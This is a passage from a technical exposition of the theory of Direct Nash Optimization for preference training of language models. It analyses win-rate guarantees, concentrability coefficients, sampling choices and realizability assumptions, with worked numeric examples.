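$$P(\pi^*\succ\pi_t) = \tfrac12 + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi^*).$$

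In the running example of three responses with $\eta=0.1$, the first two terms give 51.5%, and the full identity gives the true figure of 52.9%.

The learned policy is not $\pi^*$, but its win rate can't be far off. For one prompt, the probability of beating $\pi_t$ is the average of $r_t$ over the policy's responses. Since $r_t$ lies between 0 and 1, moving from one policy to another changes this average by at most the total variation distance between them. Therefore

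$$P(\hat\pi\succ\pi_t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi,\pi^*)\big].$$

The theorem bounds the last term because the average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance. So this inequality guarantees an improvement only when the total variation error is smaller than the KL term.

This condition is demanding. In the example the KL term is 0.015, so a distance of 0.1, which took 2.6 million pairs, is much too large. Reaching 0.015 with the same inputs takes about 110 million pairs. The bound is partly loose here because the example's win rates range only from 0.38 to 0.62. Shifting probability between responses therefore lowers the expected win rate by at most 0.23 times the amount shifted. Combined with the exact identity, this relaxes the requirement to a distance below about 0.126, or 1.6 million pairs.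 A real model's win rates are not confined to such a narrow range, because it can also produce gibberish.

Taking smaller steps leaves the number of pairs needed about the same. When $\eta$ is large, the KL term shrinks in proportion to $1/\eta$. The smallest $R_{\max}$ that realizability permits shrinks in the same proportion, and the bound on the distance shrinks with it.

The policy may still have improved when the condition fails, because regression errors can also favor $\hat\pi$, for instance by giving extra probability to the response with the highest win rate. Tsai and colleagues warn against reading too much into the guarantee when it does hold. It compares $\hat\pi$ with the previous policy under the training preference function and the training prompts, and it implies nothing about benchmark scores or about beating a fixed teacher.

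With cyclic preferences, improving on the predecessor doesn't even imply progress. In the running example, c beats a, b beats c, and a beats b, so a learner could move from a to c to b and back to a, beating its predecessor every time.

### Errors over several rounds

This is why Algorithm 1 returns a mixture of all its policies. An algorithm has *no regret* if, over many rounds, its average score falls short of the best fixed policy's by an amount that goes to zero. Swamy and colleagues show in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that if such an algorithm repeatedly plays against its own current policy, the average of its policies approaches the Nash equilibrium. The usual proof needs two learners playing each other, but they observe that one is enough. A gain for one side of a comparison is the same loss for the other, so two identical learners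 would stay identical.

The exact update $\pi_t\,e^{r_t/\eta}/Z$ has no regret when $\eta$ is suitably chosen. For whole responses treated as single actions, their rate for the *duality gap* is

$$8\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{Y}|}{T}},$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible responses. The duality gap is the best score any opponent can get against the mixture minus the worst score the mixture can get against any opponent, with wins counting 1 and losses $-1$. A gap of 0.1 means that no policy beats the mixture more than 52.5% of the time. For responses of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, $\log|\mathcal{Y}|$ is about 5,400, and the formula asks for 35 million rounds. Rosset and colleagues concede that the theory may call for many iterations; their longest run had six. The logarithm comes from starting at the uniform policy, though. In the version of the argument that Gao and colleagues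 write out, it stands in for the KL divergence from the comparison policy to the starting policy, and a trained language model starts much closer to any sensible response.

All of this assumes exact updates. Rosset and colleagues write that they "expect" the total variation errors from their theorem to add to the guarantee of Swamy and colleagues, and they offer no proof. There is a reason why the proof isn't routine. To measure progress toward some comparison policy $\pi$, the argument tracks $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t)$ from round to round. Replacing $\pi^*$ with $\hat\pi$ increases this divergence by

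$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\hat\pi(y|x)}\right],$$

which is an error in log-probability on the *comparison* policy's responses. Total variation does not control that. Suppose the target gives some response probability 0.001 and the learned policy gives it 0.00001. The distance between the two policies can be as small as 0.001. But if the comparison policy always gives that response, it has moved 4.6 further away. The fastest-growing response in the running example gained a factor of 2.8 in one round, and at that rate undoing the error would take between four and five rounds.

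Gao and colleagues do prove a result for many rounds, by tracking a different error. They complain that earlier arguments, including that of Rosset and colleagues, rest on a regression that is accurate for every single response. That is fair to the argument for convergence over rounds, though not to the one-round theorem. In their own analysis each pair contains one response from $\pi_t$ and one from a base distribution $\mu$, and they assume that the mean squared error of the fitted reward differences on such pairs is at most $\epsilon$ in every round. For general preferences, the uniform mixture of the learned policies then has a duality gap of at most

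$$4A\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{Y}|}{T}} + 2\sqrt{10\,C_\mu\,\epsilon},$$

where $A$ limits the size of the fitted rewards, measured relative to their average under $\pi_t$. The error term does not grow with $T$. Mistakes in separate rounds average out to something no larger than a typical mistake, which is roughly what Rosset and colleagues had hoped for.

The one-round analysis also supplies the missing $\epsilon$. Up to a constant, the quantity that Gao and colleagues assume to be small is $\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[D^2]$. The shorter proof bounds this expression by $16\,\eta^2R_{\max}^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$. DNO with exact labels therefore satisfies their assumption if $\mu_1=\pi_t$ in every round and the failure probability is divided among the rounds.

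The bound's drawback is its dependence on $C_\mu$, the largest value of $\pi(y|x)/\mu(y|x)$ over all responses and *all* policies $\pi$. If these include policies that always give the same response, $C_\mu$ is one over the smallest probability that $\mu$ assigns to any response, so it is at least the number of possible responses. With a fixed reward in place of win rates, Gao and colleagues need $\mu$ to cover only the policy they compare against. A Nash equilibrium policy has to perform well against every opponent, and they cite results on Markov games (games played over many steps) which prove that covering a single policy is not enough in that setting. They conjecture that general preferences require broader coverage and leave open how much is necessary.

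## What the concentrability coefficient measures

The coefficient $C_\mu$ in the many-round result of Gao and colleagues has to cover every policy. The one-round theorem of Rosset and colleagues uses a much smaller quantity, the ratio between two averages of the squared log-ratio difference $D^2$:

$$C = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi^*,\,y_2\sim\hat\pi}\big[D^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\mu_1,\,y_2\sim\mu_2}\big[D^2\big]}.$$

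The denominator is the error on the kind of pairs the learner trained on, which more data will reduce. The numerator is the error on responses that the target and learned policies would give, which the proof converts into total variation. If the two averages are equal, $C$ is 1 and the change of measure adds no extra factor to the bound.

### An example with three responses

Take one prompt with three possible responses, a target $\pi^* = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and a learned policy $\hat\pi = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$. The errors $L = \log(\pi^*/\hat\pi)$ are 0.154, 0 and $-0.693$. Suppose both responses in every training pair come from $\mu = (0.5, 0.49, 0.01)$, so that the third response is rare in the data. Two copies of the same response always have $D=0$, which leaves three kinds of pair that matter:

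| Responses in the pair | $D^2$ | Share of pairs under $\pi^*\times\hat\pi$ | Share of pairs in the data | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.024 | 26% | 49% | 0.53 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.718 | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.480 | 6% | 0.98% | 6.1 |

Multiplying $D^2$ by the shares and adding up gives 0.179 for the numerator and 0.0235 for the denominator, so $C$ is about 7.6.

The coefficient is 7.6, even though one kind of pair is 20 times too rare, because it is a weighted average of the last column. Each row's weight is its share of the error in the data, which gives weights of 49%, 31% and 20%. Response 3 appears in only 2% of the mixed pairs' data, but the disagreement about it is so large that those few pairs account for half the measured error. The regression therefore gives some weight to this disagreement, but less than it should.

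If both responses come from the target instead, $\mu_1=\mu_2=\pi^*$, the ratios of shares become 0.93, 1.43 and 1.5, and $C$ drops to about 1.4. Choosing $\mu_1=\pi^*$ and $\mu_2=\hat\pi$ would make $C$ exactly 1, but $\hat\pi$ doesn't exist until after training. $C$ can also be lower than 1. Data split evenly between responses 1 and 3 would give 0.50, because every pair containing both responses would then have the largest disagreement. Choosing that split on purpose requires knowing in advance where the learned policy will be wrong.

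### The learned policy inside the definition

Rosset and colleagues leave $\hat\pi$ in the ratio to guide the choice of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The formal theorem replaces the ratio with a constant that holds for every policy the algorithm could return, a set they call the *feasible solution space*.

How much larger does this make it? The $\hat\pi$ above is better suited to a learner with noisy labels. With exact labels, $\hat\pi$ matches every sampled pair, so it could be wrong about responses 1 and 2 only if no pair contained both of them. After ten pairs the probability of that is 0.1%. A mistake about response 3 is far more likely. After 100 pairs there is still a 14% chance that response 3 has never met either of the others, and then the regression fixes the ratio of the first two at 7 to 2 and leaves the probability of the third free. Call that probability $q$. All the error now sits in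 pairs that contain response 3 and something else, and the coefficient is

$$C = \frac{0.1\,(1-q)+0.9\,q}{2\times 0.01\times 0.99} = \frac{0.1+0.8\,q}{0.0198}.$$

For $q=0.2$ this is 13, for $q=0.5$ it is 25, and it approaches 45 as $q$ approaches 1. The formal coefficient has to cover all of these cases, except those that the bound $R_{\max}$ on log-ratios excludes.

Read literally, the definition is even more demanding. When $\mu_1=\mu_2$, there is a tiny but positive probability that every pair in the sample consists of two copies of the same response. Such a sample excludes no policy, so the feasible set would be the entire class. Rosset and colleagues evidently mean something narrower, since they compare the set to the *version space* of reinforcement learning theory, which keeps only policies with a small loss. On that reading, the set shrinks as data accumulate, and the coefficient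 shrinks with it. In the example, $C$ falls from 45 towards 9.1 as $q$ falls towards its true value of 0.1. It does not fall below 9.1, however small the remaining error, because shrinking all errors by the same factor changes the numerator and the denominator equally.

In offline reinforcement learning, the coefficient cannot be computed exactly from data because its definition involves the unknown optimal policy, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The ratio for one trained $\hat\pi$ is somewhat easier to estimate. On any pair, $D$ equals $(\Delta - h_{\hat\pi})/\eta$, and both terms are available if the win rates are known. A practitioner could draw $y_2$ from $\hat\pi$, draw $y_1$ from $\pi_t$ with weights proportional to $e^{r/\eta}$ to imitate the target, and average. The estimate would be unreliable when rare pairs contribute much of the denominator. In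 the first example, a sample of 100 data pairs would contain about two that involve response 3 and another response, and half of the denominator depends on those two.

### When the data omit a response

Now suppose the data omit the third response. Take $\pi^* = (0.45, 0.45, 0.1)$ and $\hat\pi = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$, with data split evenly between the first two responses. The learned policy underestimates both of their probabilities by the same factor, 1.125, so their log-ratios agree, $D=0$ on every pair in the data, and the denominator is zero. In the numerator, 26% of pairs contain response 3 and one of the others, each with $D^2 = 0.658$, so the numerator is 0.171. The coefficient is therefore infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee, although the total variation distance between the two policies is only 0.1.

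The ratio can still be finite for some $\hat\pi$ when the data omit a response. With the policies of the first example and the same evenly split data, $C$ would be 15, because that $\hat\pi$ also makes a mistake about responses 1 and 2, which the data can reveal. However, more data would shrink that mistake and leave the one about the omitted response, so the ratio would grow without limit.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) contains a related theorem about DPO trained by gradient descent. When a high-reward response never appears in the preference pairs, training gives the policy no signal to move towards it, and minimizing the loss further doesn't help.

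For a real language model, the coefficient can still be finite even if the data never include response 3, because the same parameters determine the model's predictions for all responses. If training on responses 1 and 2 also determines the prediction for response 3, then the policy class contains no $\hat\pi$ that is right about the first two and wrong about the third. Whether the coefficient is finite therefore depends on the policy class, which the simplest upper bound on $C$ does not take into account.

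### The worst-case bound

That upper bound uses only ratios of probabilities. Write the numerator as an average over the data distribution, with each pair weighted by how much more often $\pi^*\times\hat\pi$ produces it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*\times\hat\pi}\big[D^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_1\times\mu_2}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\mu_1(y_1|x)}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi(y_2|x)}{\mu_2(y_2|x)}\;D^2\right].$$

Replacing each ratio with its largest value gives

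$$C \;\le\; \left(\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\mu_1(y|x)}\right)\left(\max_{x,y}\frac{\hat\pi(y|x)}{\mu_2(y|x)}\right).$$

Rosset and colleagues print a single maximum, with the same response in both factors:

$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi^*(y|x)\,\hat\pi(y|x)}{\mu_1(y|x)\,\mu_2(y|x)}.$$

The printed expression is not an upper bound on the coefficient. For example, suppose there are two possible responses, with $\pi^*=(0.9,0.1)$, $\hat\pi=(0.1,0.9)$ and uniform data. The responses in a pair differ in 82% of the pairs from $\pi^*\times\hat\pi$ and in 50% of the data pairs, so the coefficient is 1.64. The printed expression is only $0.09/0.25=0.36$ for either response, while the version with two maxima gives $1.8\times1.8=3.24$, which is above the coefficient. The printed expression fails because it uses the same response in both factors, so it covers only pairs of identical responses, the only pairs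 for which $D$ is zero by definition.

The correct bound is often very loose. In the first example, the maxima are 10 and 20, both from response 3, so the bound is 200, while the true value is 7.6. Most of the excess again comes from pairing response 3 with itself. Excluding identical pairs from the maximum lowers the bound to 28.

The looseness is severe for long responses because the ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* constructs a problem of $H$ steps in which the largest ratio at any single step is $C$ and the largest ratio for a complete trajectory is $C^H$. Rosset and colleagues expect the actual coefficient to stay well below the worst case, reasoning that fine-tuning doesn't change a language model's behavior very much, but they offer no measurement.

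### Other ways to measure coverage

The literature contains half a dozen coefficients related to this one, and authors rarely say how the sizes compare. The table gives their values for the target $\pi^*=(0.7,0.2,0.1)$ and three data distributions: $(0.5,0.49,0.01)$, in which response 3 is rare; one equal to the target; and $(0.5,0.5,0)$, which omits response 3. The function $f$ is an error that can take any value on each response, and $\bar f$ is $f$ minus its average under $\mu$.

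| Coefficient | Definition for one prompt | Response 3 rare | Data equal to target | Response 3 omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum density ratio | $\max_y \pi^*(y)/\mu(y)$ | 10 | 1 | infinite |
| Average density ratio | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\pi^*/\mu]$ | 2.1 | 1 | infinite |
| Squared-error ratio | $\sup_f \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\bar f^2]\,/\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\bar f^2]$ | 9.9 | 1 | infinite |
| Reward-difference coefficient, squared | $\sup_f (\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f])^2\,/\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu\times\mu}[(f(y_1)-f(y_2))^2]$ | 0.53 | 0 | infinite |
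| Feature covariance, one feature per response | Smallest $C$ with $V(\pi^*)\preceq C\,V(\mu)$ | 9.1 | 1 | infinite |
| Feature covariance, responses 2 and 3 share a feature | Same | 0.84 | 1 | 0.84 |

The maximum density ratio is the strictest of these measures because one badly covered response determines it, however rarely the target gives that response. The average density ratio weights each response by its probability under the target. If the target gives a response 1% of the time and the data contain it 0.01% of the time, the maximum ratio is 100, but the average is only 1.98. *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar example in which the maximum grows without limit while an averaged version stays constant. Huang and colleagues write the average as one plus twice the chi-squared divergence because they define the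 divergence with a factor of one half.

What does the averaging give up? By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average density ratio limits the average *size* of an error under the target:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|f|\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\pi/\mu]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f^2]}.$$

It does not limit the average square. In the 1% example, an error confined to the rare response has an average square 100 times larger under the target than in the data. That looks like bad news for the DNO proof, which transfers squares. But total variation doesn't need them. For a single prompt,

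$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi,\pi^*) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*\times\hat\pi}\big[|D|\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{A\,B\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu_1\times\mu_2}[D^2]}, \qquad A=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*}{\mu_1}\right],\quad B=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\!\left[\frac{\hat\pi}{\mu_2}\right].$$

The right-hand inequality again follows from Cauchy-Schwarz. For the left-hand inequality, averaging over $y_2$ inside the absolute value cannot increase the result, and it leaves $|L(y_1)+\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)|$. This is at least $L(y_1)$ wherever $L(y_1)$ is positive. Since $\log u\ge 1-1/u$, the average of those positive terms is at least the total variation distance.

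So the product of two *average* ratios can replace $C/8$ in the bound for one prompt. In the three-response example, this makes the bound looser, since the product is 9.9 and $C/8$ is 0.95. In the 1% example, with $\hat\pi$ close to $\pi^*$, it makes the bound tighter, since the product is 3.9 and $C/8$ is about 12. With many prompts, the same argument bounds the average distance instead of the average squared distance.

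**Ratios of squared errors.** Agarwal and colleagues assume that, for every policy in the class, the average squared error in log-probability under the target is at most a constant times the average under the data. They first subtract the error's average under the data, because preference pairs can't reveal an error that is the same for all responses. Their condition holds whenever the maximum density ratio is at most $C$. The table lets $f$ be any function, which makes the squared-error ratio almost as large as the maximum density ratio. The squared-error ratio improves only if the class rules out some patterns of error. It is the closest to the DNO coefficient, but it uses one response from $\pi^*$ where DNO uses a pair from $\pi^*\times\hat\pi$.

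**Reward differences.** The coefficient in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* answers a narrower question: by how much could a reward function that fits the data misjudge the advantage of a target policy over a reference policy? Using the notation for prompts and responses from *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), which restates it for language models, and writing $e = r^\star - r$ for the error of a candidate reward function $r$ relative to the true reward $r^\star$, it is

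$$\max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi'}\big[e(x,y)-e(x,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,y'\sim\mu}\big[(e(x,y)-e(x,y'))^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

The numerator has no square, so errors of opposite sign cancel. If the reference $\pi'$ is the target itself, they cancel completely and the coefficient is zero. When the reference policy and both data sources are the same $\mu$ and the class contains every function, the square of the coefficient equals half the chi-squared divergence between $\pi^*$ and $\mu$, which is why the 0.53 in the table is small. The original paper also bounds the coefficient by the square root of the maximum density ratio between the target and the first data source. The coefficient can equal this bound when the second source never produces the target's responses.

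This coefficient takes small values, but it bounds only the error in a policy's *average reward*. Two policies can have the same average reward and share no responses, so the theorem's bound on total variation distance needs one of the stronger measures.

**Features.** The measures so far treat responses as unrelated unless the class $\mathcal{R}$ or $\Pi$ relates them. Kim and colleagues relate responses explicitly for a *linear softmax* class. Each response has a feature vector $\phi(x,y)$, and the log-probability ratio between a policy and the base model is a weighted sum of these features, up to a constant for each prompt. Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of the features when responses come from $\pi$. The coverage coefficient is the smallest $C$ such that, in every direction of the feature space, the variance under the target is at most $C$ times the variance under the data.

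Errors in log-probability are linear in the features, and the average of $D^2$ over two independent draws from the same distribution is twice the variance of $L$. So when $\mu_1=\mu_2$ and $\hat\pi$ is close to $\pi^*$, the DNO coefficient is a ratio of two variances, and the coverage coefficient of Kim and colleagues is the largest value of that ratio over all possible errors. With a separate feature for each response, this gives the 9.1 in the table.

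If responses 2 and 3 share a feature, no function in the class can be right about one and wrong about the other. Comparisons between 1 and 2 are then enough to learn about 3, so the coefficient is 0.84 even when the data omit response 3, while the largest density ratio is infinite. This is the best available account of how preference training can work when the data contain so few of the possible responses, but it assumes a linear class with known features. A language model's feature map is not given in advance, and its features change during fine-tuning.

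*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* recovers an older linear version as a special case. This version measures coverage in only one direction, the average feature difference between target and reference. It differs from the covariance version in the same way that the reward-difference coefficient differs from the squared-error ratio.

### One policy or all policies

Each of these measures can apply to one policy or to many. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines $C^\pi$ as the maximum density ratio of a single policy $\pi$, and the uniform coefficient as the maximum of $C^\pi$ over all policies. When the data distribution is $(0.5,0.49,0.01)$, the target's single-policy coefficient is 10. The uniform coefficient is 100 because one of the policies always gives response 3. If the target never gave response 3, its coefficient would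 be at most 2.04, but the uniform coefficient would still be 100.

*A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, calls all-policy coverage difficult to satisfy and instead requires coverage of only a single policy, because the all-policy coefficient can grow with the size of the state space. Even with better data, the all-policy coefficient would be at least the number of possible responses, since this lower bound holds for any data distribution.

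The DNO coefficient falls in between. It resembles a single-policy measure because its numerator involves only two policies, but one of them is $\hat\pi$, and the learner doesn't control in advance where $\hat\pi$ puts its probability. The formal version accounts for every feasible $\hat\pi$, as in the *generalized concentrability* of *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022). That quantity is the smallest constant that works for every value function in one class and every policy in another.

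The condition of Agarwal and colleagues weights errors by the target alone. For the earlier learner, which has the ratio of the first two responses right and gives the third a probability of $q$, the ratio under this condition is 9.9 for every $q$, because the target gives response 3 a tenth of the time regardless of what the learner does. The DNO ratio is 25 for $q=0.5$ and approaches 45 as $q$ approaches 1. Under DNO, a learned policy that puts more probability on poorly covered responses therefore raises its own coefficient. Pessimistic algorithms obtain guarantees that depend on a single policy by discouraging this shift, but the DNO regression has no mechanism for doing so.

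### Where to draw the two responses

The trainer of a language model can choose $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, so Rosset and colleagues ask which choice keeps $C$ small. The responses in the numerator come from $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$, which are close if training works, so both $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ should be close to $\pi^*$. The trainer can't sample directly from $\pi^*$, but can either sample from the current policy $\pi_t$ and accept a somewhat larger coefficient, or use *rejection sampling* to turn samples from $\pi_t$ into samples from $\pi^*$.

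Rejection sampling draws a response from $\pi_t$ and keeps it with probability $e^{(r(x,y)-r_{\text{best}})/\eta}$, where $r_{\text{best}}$ is the highest win rate of any response. The kept responses follow $\pi^*$ exactly. On average the sampler needs

$$M = \max_y\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}$$

draws for each response it keeps. In the running example of cyclic preferences, $M$ is 2.8, the factor by which response c gains.

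Rosset and colleagues argue that this cost is likely to be comparable to the coefficient one incurs by training on samples from $\pi_t$. They don't work it out, but for $\hat\pi$ close to $\pi^*$ it takes one line. The coefficient is then a ratio of variances, and

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(L) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[(L-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[L])^2\big] \;\le\; M\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(L).$$

So $C$ is at most $M$. A trainer can sample from $\pi_t$ and use up to 2.8 times as many pairs, or discard some responses so that the rest follow $\pi^*$, which requires an average of 2.8 draws per response kept. Both methods generate about the same number of responses.

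The total cost also includes scoring the generated responses. In their own large run, Rosset and colleagues spent about \$6,000 per round on sampling and about \$34,000 on having GPT-4 score the results. Rejection sampling would save on scoring only if the sampler could decide which responses to keep without it, but that decision depends on the win rate, which the scoring is used to estimate. A cheaper approximate reward model might solve this problem, but it would introduce its own errors. The sampler also has to know $r_{\text{best}}$. If it uses the theoretical ceiling of 1 when the true maximum is 0.62, the number of draws in the running example rises from 2.8 to 129.

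Sampling from $\pi_t$ has a second advantage, unrelated to coverage. The reward in DNO is the win rate *against $\pi_t$*, so samples from $\pi_t$ can serve as each other's opponents, while samples from any other source would need a separate set of opponents. The practical algorithm draws several responses per prompt and computes win rates by comparing them with one another and with a response from GPT-4.

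Adding responses from a stronger teacher is fairly safe for coverage. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the samples comes from the teacher, no density ratio rises by more than a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 1.2 when one response in six is the teacher's. The ratios fall for responses that are likely under the target policy and the teacher but rare under $\pi_t$. However, the practical algorithm then trains only on pairs with a wide margin between winner and loser. These pairs are no longer independent draws from $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, so the coefficient as defined doesn't describe the data used for training.

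Larger steps worsen $\pi_t$'s coverage of the target. In the running example, halving $\eta$ to 0.05 makes the step larger and doubles $M$ to 5.6. Kim and colleagues study how coverage changes over repeated rounds. They define a local version of their coefficient as the worst coverage of the target by any policy within a distance $r$ of it in parameter space. This local coefficient equals 1 at $r=0$ and never exceeds $e^{2r}$. Each successful round brings the sampling policy closer to the target. This improves the coverage of the next batch, which makes the next round more accurate. They call this the *coverage improvement principle* and name DNO among the methods that benefit.

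Their analysis, however, keeps the target fixed, with one Bradley-Terry reward and one base model. In DNO the target changes each round, so the sampling policy is always one update behind. The ratio $M$ for a round depends on $\eta$ and on how much the win rates vary, and it falls towards 1 only if the win rates even out, as they do near a Nash equilibrium.

Sampling near the policy also isn't optimal. For the target $(0.7,0.2,0.1)$, sampling from $(0.5,0.25,0.25)$ gives a feature-covariance coefficient of 0.95, slightly better than the 1 from sampling the target itself, because unlikely responses provide more information than their probability suggests. Kim and colleagues build a sampler on this idea, using a *G-optimal design* that spreads comparisons over the feature space and can be computed before training. This design removes the dependence on coverage, but it assumes the linear class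 and its known features.

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) studies a different setting, in which the learner must choose which comparisons to request because each one takes a human's time. The learner can't act in the real environment, so it simulates trajectories in a model of that environment. The paper's theory and experiments both support requesting comparisons that narrow the set of candidate optimal policies over comparisons that are most informative about the reward function in general.

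### Why reward estimation may call for two sources

Rosset and colleagues note an apparent conflict with earlier work. Their regression looks almost the same as fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model, yet under the theory of reward models $y_1$ and $y_2$ should come from two *distinct* distributions, while under theirs the two should be similar. The recommendations differ because the concentrability coefficients have different numerators.

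The reward-difference coefficient compares a target policy with a reference policy. Suppose the target always gives response c and the reference always gives response a, so the learner needs to estimate the reward gap between c and a. If $\mu_1$ is the target and $\mu_2$ the reference, every pair compares c with a, and the squared coefficient is 1. If both responses come from an even mixture of the two policies, half the pairs contain the same response twice and carry no information about the gap, so the squared coefficient is 2 and the learner needs twice as many pairs. If both responses come from the target, no pair is informative and the coefficient is infinite.

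*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a stronger asymmetry when people compare single actions instead of whole trajectories. In that setting, the learner picks the action with the highest estimated advantage, so overestimating *any* action can lead it to choose the wrong one. The corresponding coefficient uses one action drawn from the optimal policy and another drawn uniformly from all actions. To keep it finite, $\mu_1$ should cover the optimal policy and $\mu_2$ the whole action space.

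In DNO the two policies in the numerator are $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$, which are supposed to be nearly the same. Rosset and colleagues prefer two sources near the current policy as long as they expect the learned policy to be accurate. When it isn't, following their advice can make the coefficient larger. For the earlier pair $\pi^*=(0.9,0.1)$ and $\hat\pi=(0.1,0.9)$, drawing both responses from the target gives a coefficient of 4.6, because 82% of the data pairs consist of two identical responses. Uniform sampling, which ignores the target, gives 1.64.

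## The realizability and boundedness assumptions

Good coverage helps little if the regression can't represent its target, so the theorem of Rosset and colleagues also requires the class $\Pi$ to contain $\pi^*$ (realizability). It further requires all log-ratios to stay within $R_{\max}$ (boundedness). The two assumptions are in tension because a larger class is more likely to contain $\pi^*$ but usually has a larger $R_{\max}$. A larger class also increases $\log|\Pi|$.

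### Three versions of realizability

One round of DNO only requires $\Pi$ to contain the exact update of $\pi_t$. But $\pi_t$ depends on random data, so the formal assumption covers every policy that could have been $\pi_t$. For each such policy $\pi$, it defines the exact update $\pi\,e^{r_\pi/\eta}/Z_\pi$, where $r_\pi$ is the win rate against $\pi$, but the printed sentence ends without stating a conclusion. The missing conclusion must be that the update belongs to $\Pi$, because the proof uses it.

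No finite class satisfies this closure condition when one response beats all the others and another loses to all the others. Every exact update then raises the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's, so the update of the policy with the highest ratio lies outside the class. Yet the counting argument behind $\log|\Pi|$ needs a finite class. Giving each round its own class, large enough to contain the updates of the previous round's policies, removes the conflict and is enough for a theorem about one round.

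Huang and colleagues ask for only one policy. Their algorithm, χPO, is a variant of DPO that penalizes chi-squared divergence as well as KL, and the class must contain the optimum of that objective. If $\beta$ is the weight on the penalties and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the policy that produced the pairs, this optimum satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right] + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

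DPO's target has only the logarithm, so a class built for one target will usually omit the other. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, DPO's target can multiply a response's probability by up to $e^{10}$, about 22,000, while the χPO target can multiply it by at most 11. Huang and colleagues show how to build a suitable class by converting each reward function in a candidate set into its optimal policy. The class then contains the target whenever the set contains the true reward.

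Agarwal and colleagues' version of realizability requires one policy in the class to minimize the expected loss on every pair of responses separately. This restricts the preferences as much as the class. For the logistic loss, the best prediction on a pair is the log-odds of the preference, but a policy assigns each response one number and can only predict the difference between the two numbers. In the cyclic example, the log-odds of a over b, b over c and c over a are each $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Differences around a cycle must sum to zero, but these log-odds sum to 2.08, so no class satisfies the assumption, however large. DNO avoids this problem because it fits win rates.

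Changing the loss can also break the assumption. If three responses have Bradley-Terry rewards of 2, 1 and 0, each beats the next 73.1% of the time, and the best beats the worst 88.1% of the time. With hard labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the squared loss is minimized by differences of 0.462 between neighbors and 0.762 between the best and worst. These are inconsistent, because two differences of 0.462 add up to 0.924. The preferences therefore satisfy the assumption for DPO's loss but violate it for the squared loss. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the preference model behind the squared loss is the less realistic of the two.

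### When the class omits the target

Unless the realizability assumption holds, the target depends on how the trainer sampled the pairs.

Suppose $\pi_t$ gives each of three responses a probability of 1/3, their win rates are 0.513, 0.583 and 0.404, and $\eta=0.1$. The target is then $(0.3, 0.6, 0.1)$. Let $\Pi$ contain only policies that give responses 2 and 3 equal probability, perhaps because the model's features don't distinguish them. The regression can adjust just one thing, the ratio of response 1 to either of the others. Pairs of 1 and 2 call for a ratio of 0.5, and pairs of 1 and 3 call for a ratio of 3. With unlimited data, the result is a compromise weighted by how often each pair occurs:

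| Pairs in the data | Learned policy | Distance to target | Win rate against $\pi_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 and 2 | (0.20, 0.40, 0.40) | 0.30 | 49.7% |
| Both responses from the target | (0.24, 0.38, 0.38) | 0.28 | 49.8% |
| Both responses uniform | (0.38, 0.31, 0.31) | 0.29 | 50.1% |
| Only 1 and 3 | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.40 | 50.5% |

The target itself would win 54.4% of the time. In the first two rows, the learned policy is worse than its predecessor, even though the second row uses the sampling scheme that coverage theory recommends. The failure in the first row is harder to detect because the policy fits every pair in its data perfectly, so the problem doesn't show up in the training loss.

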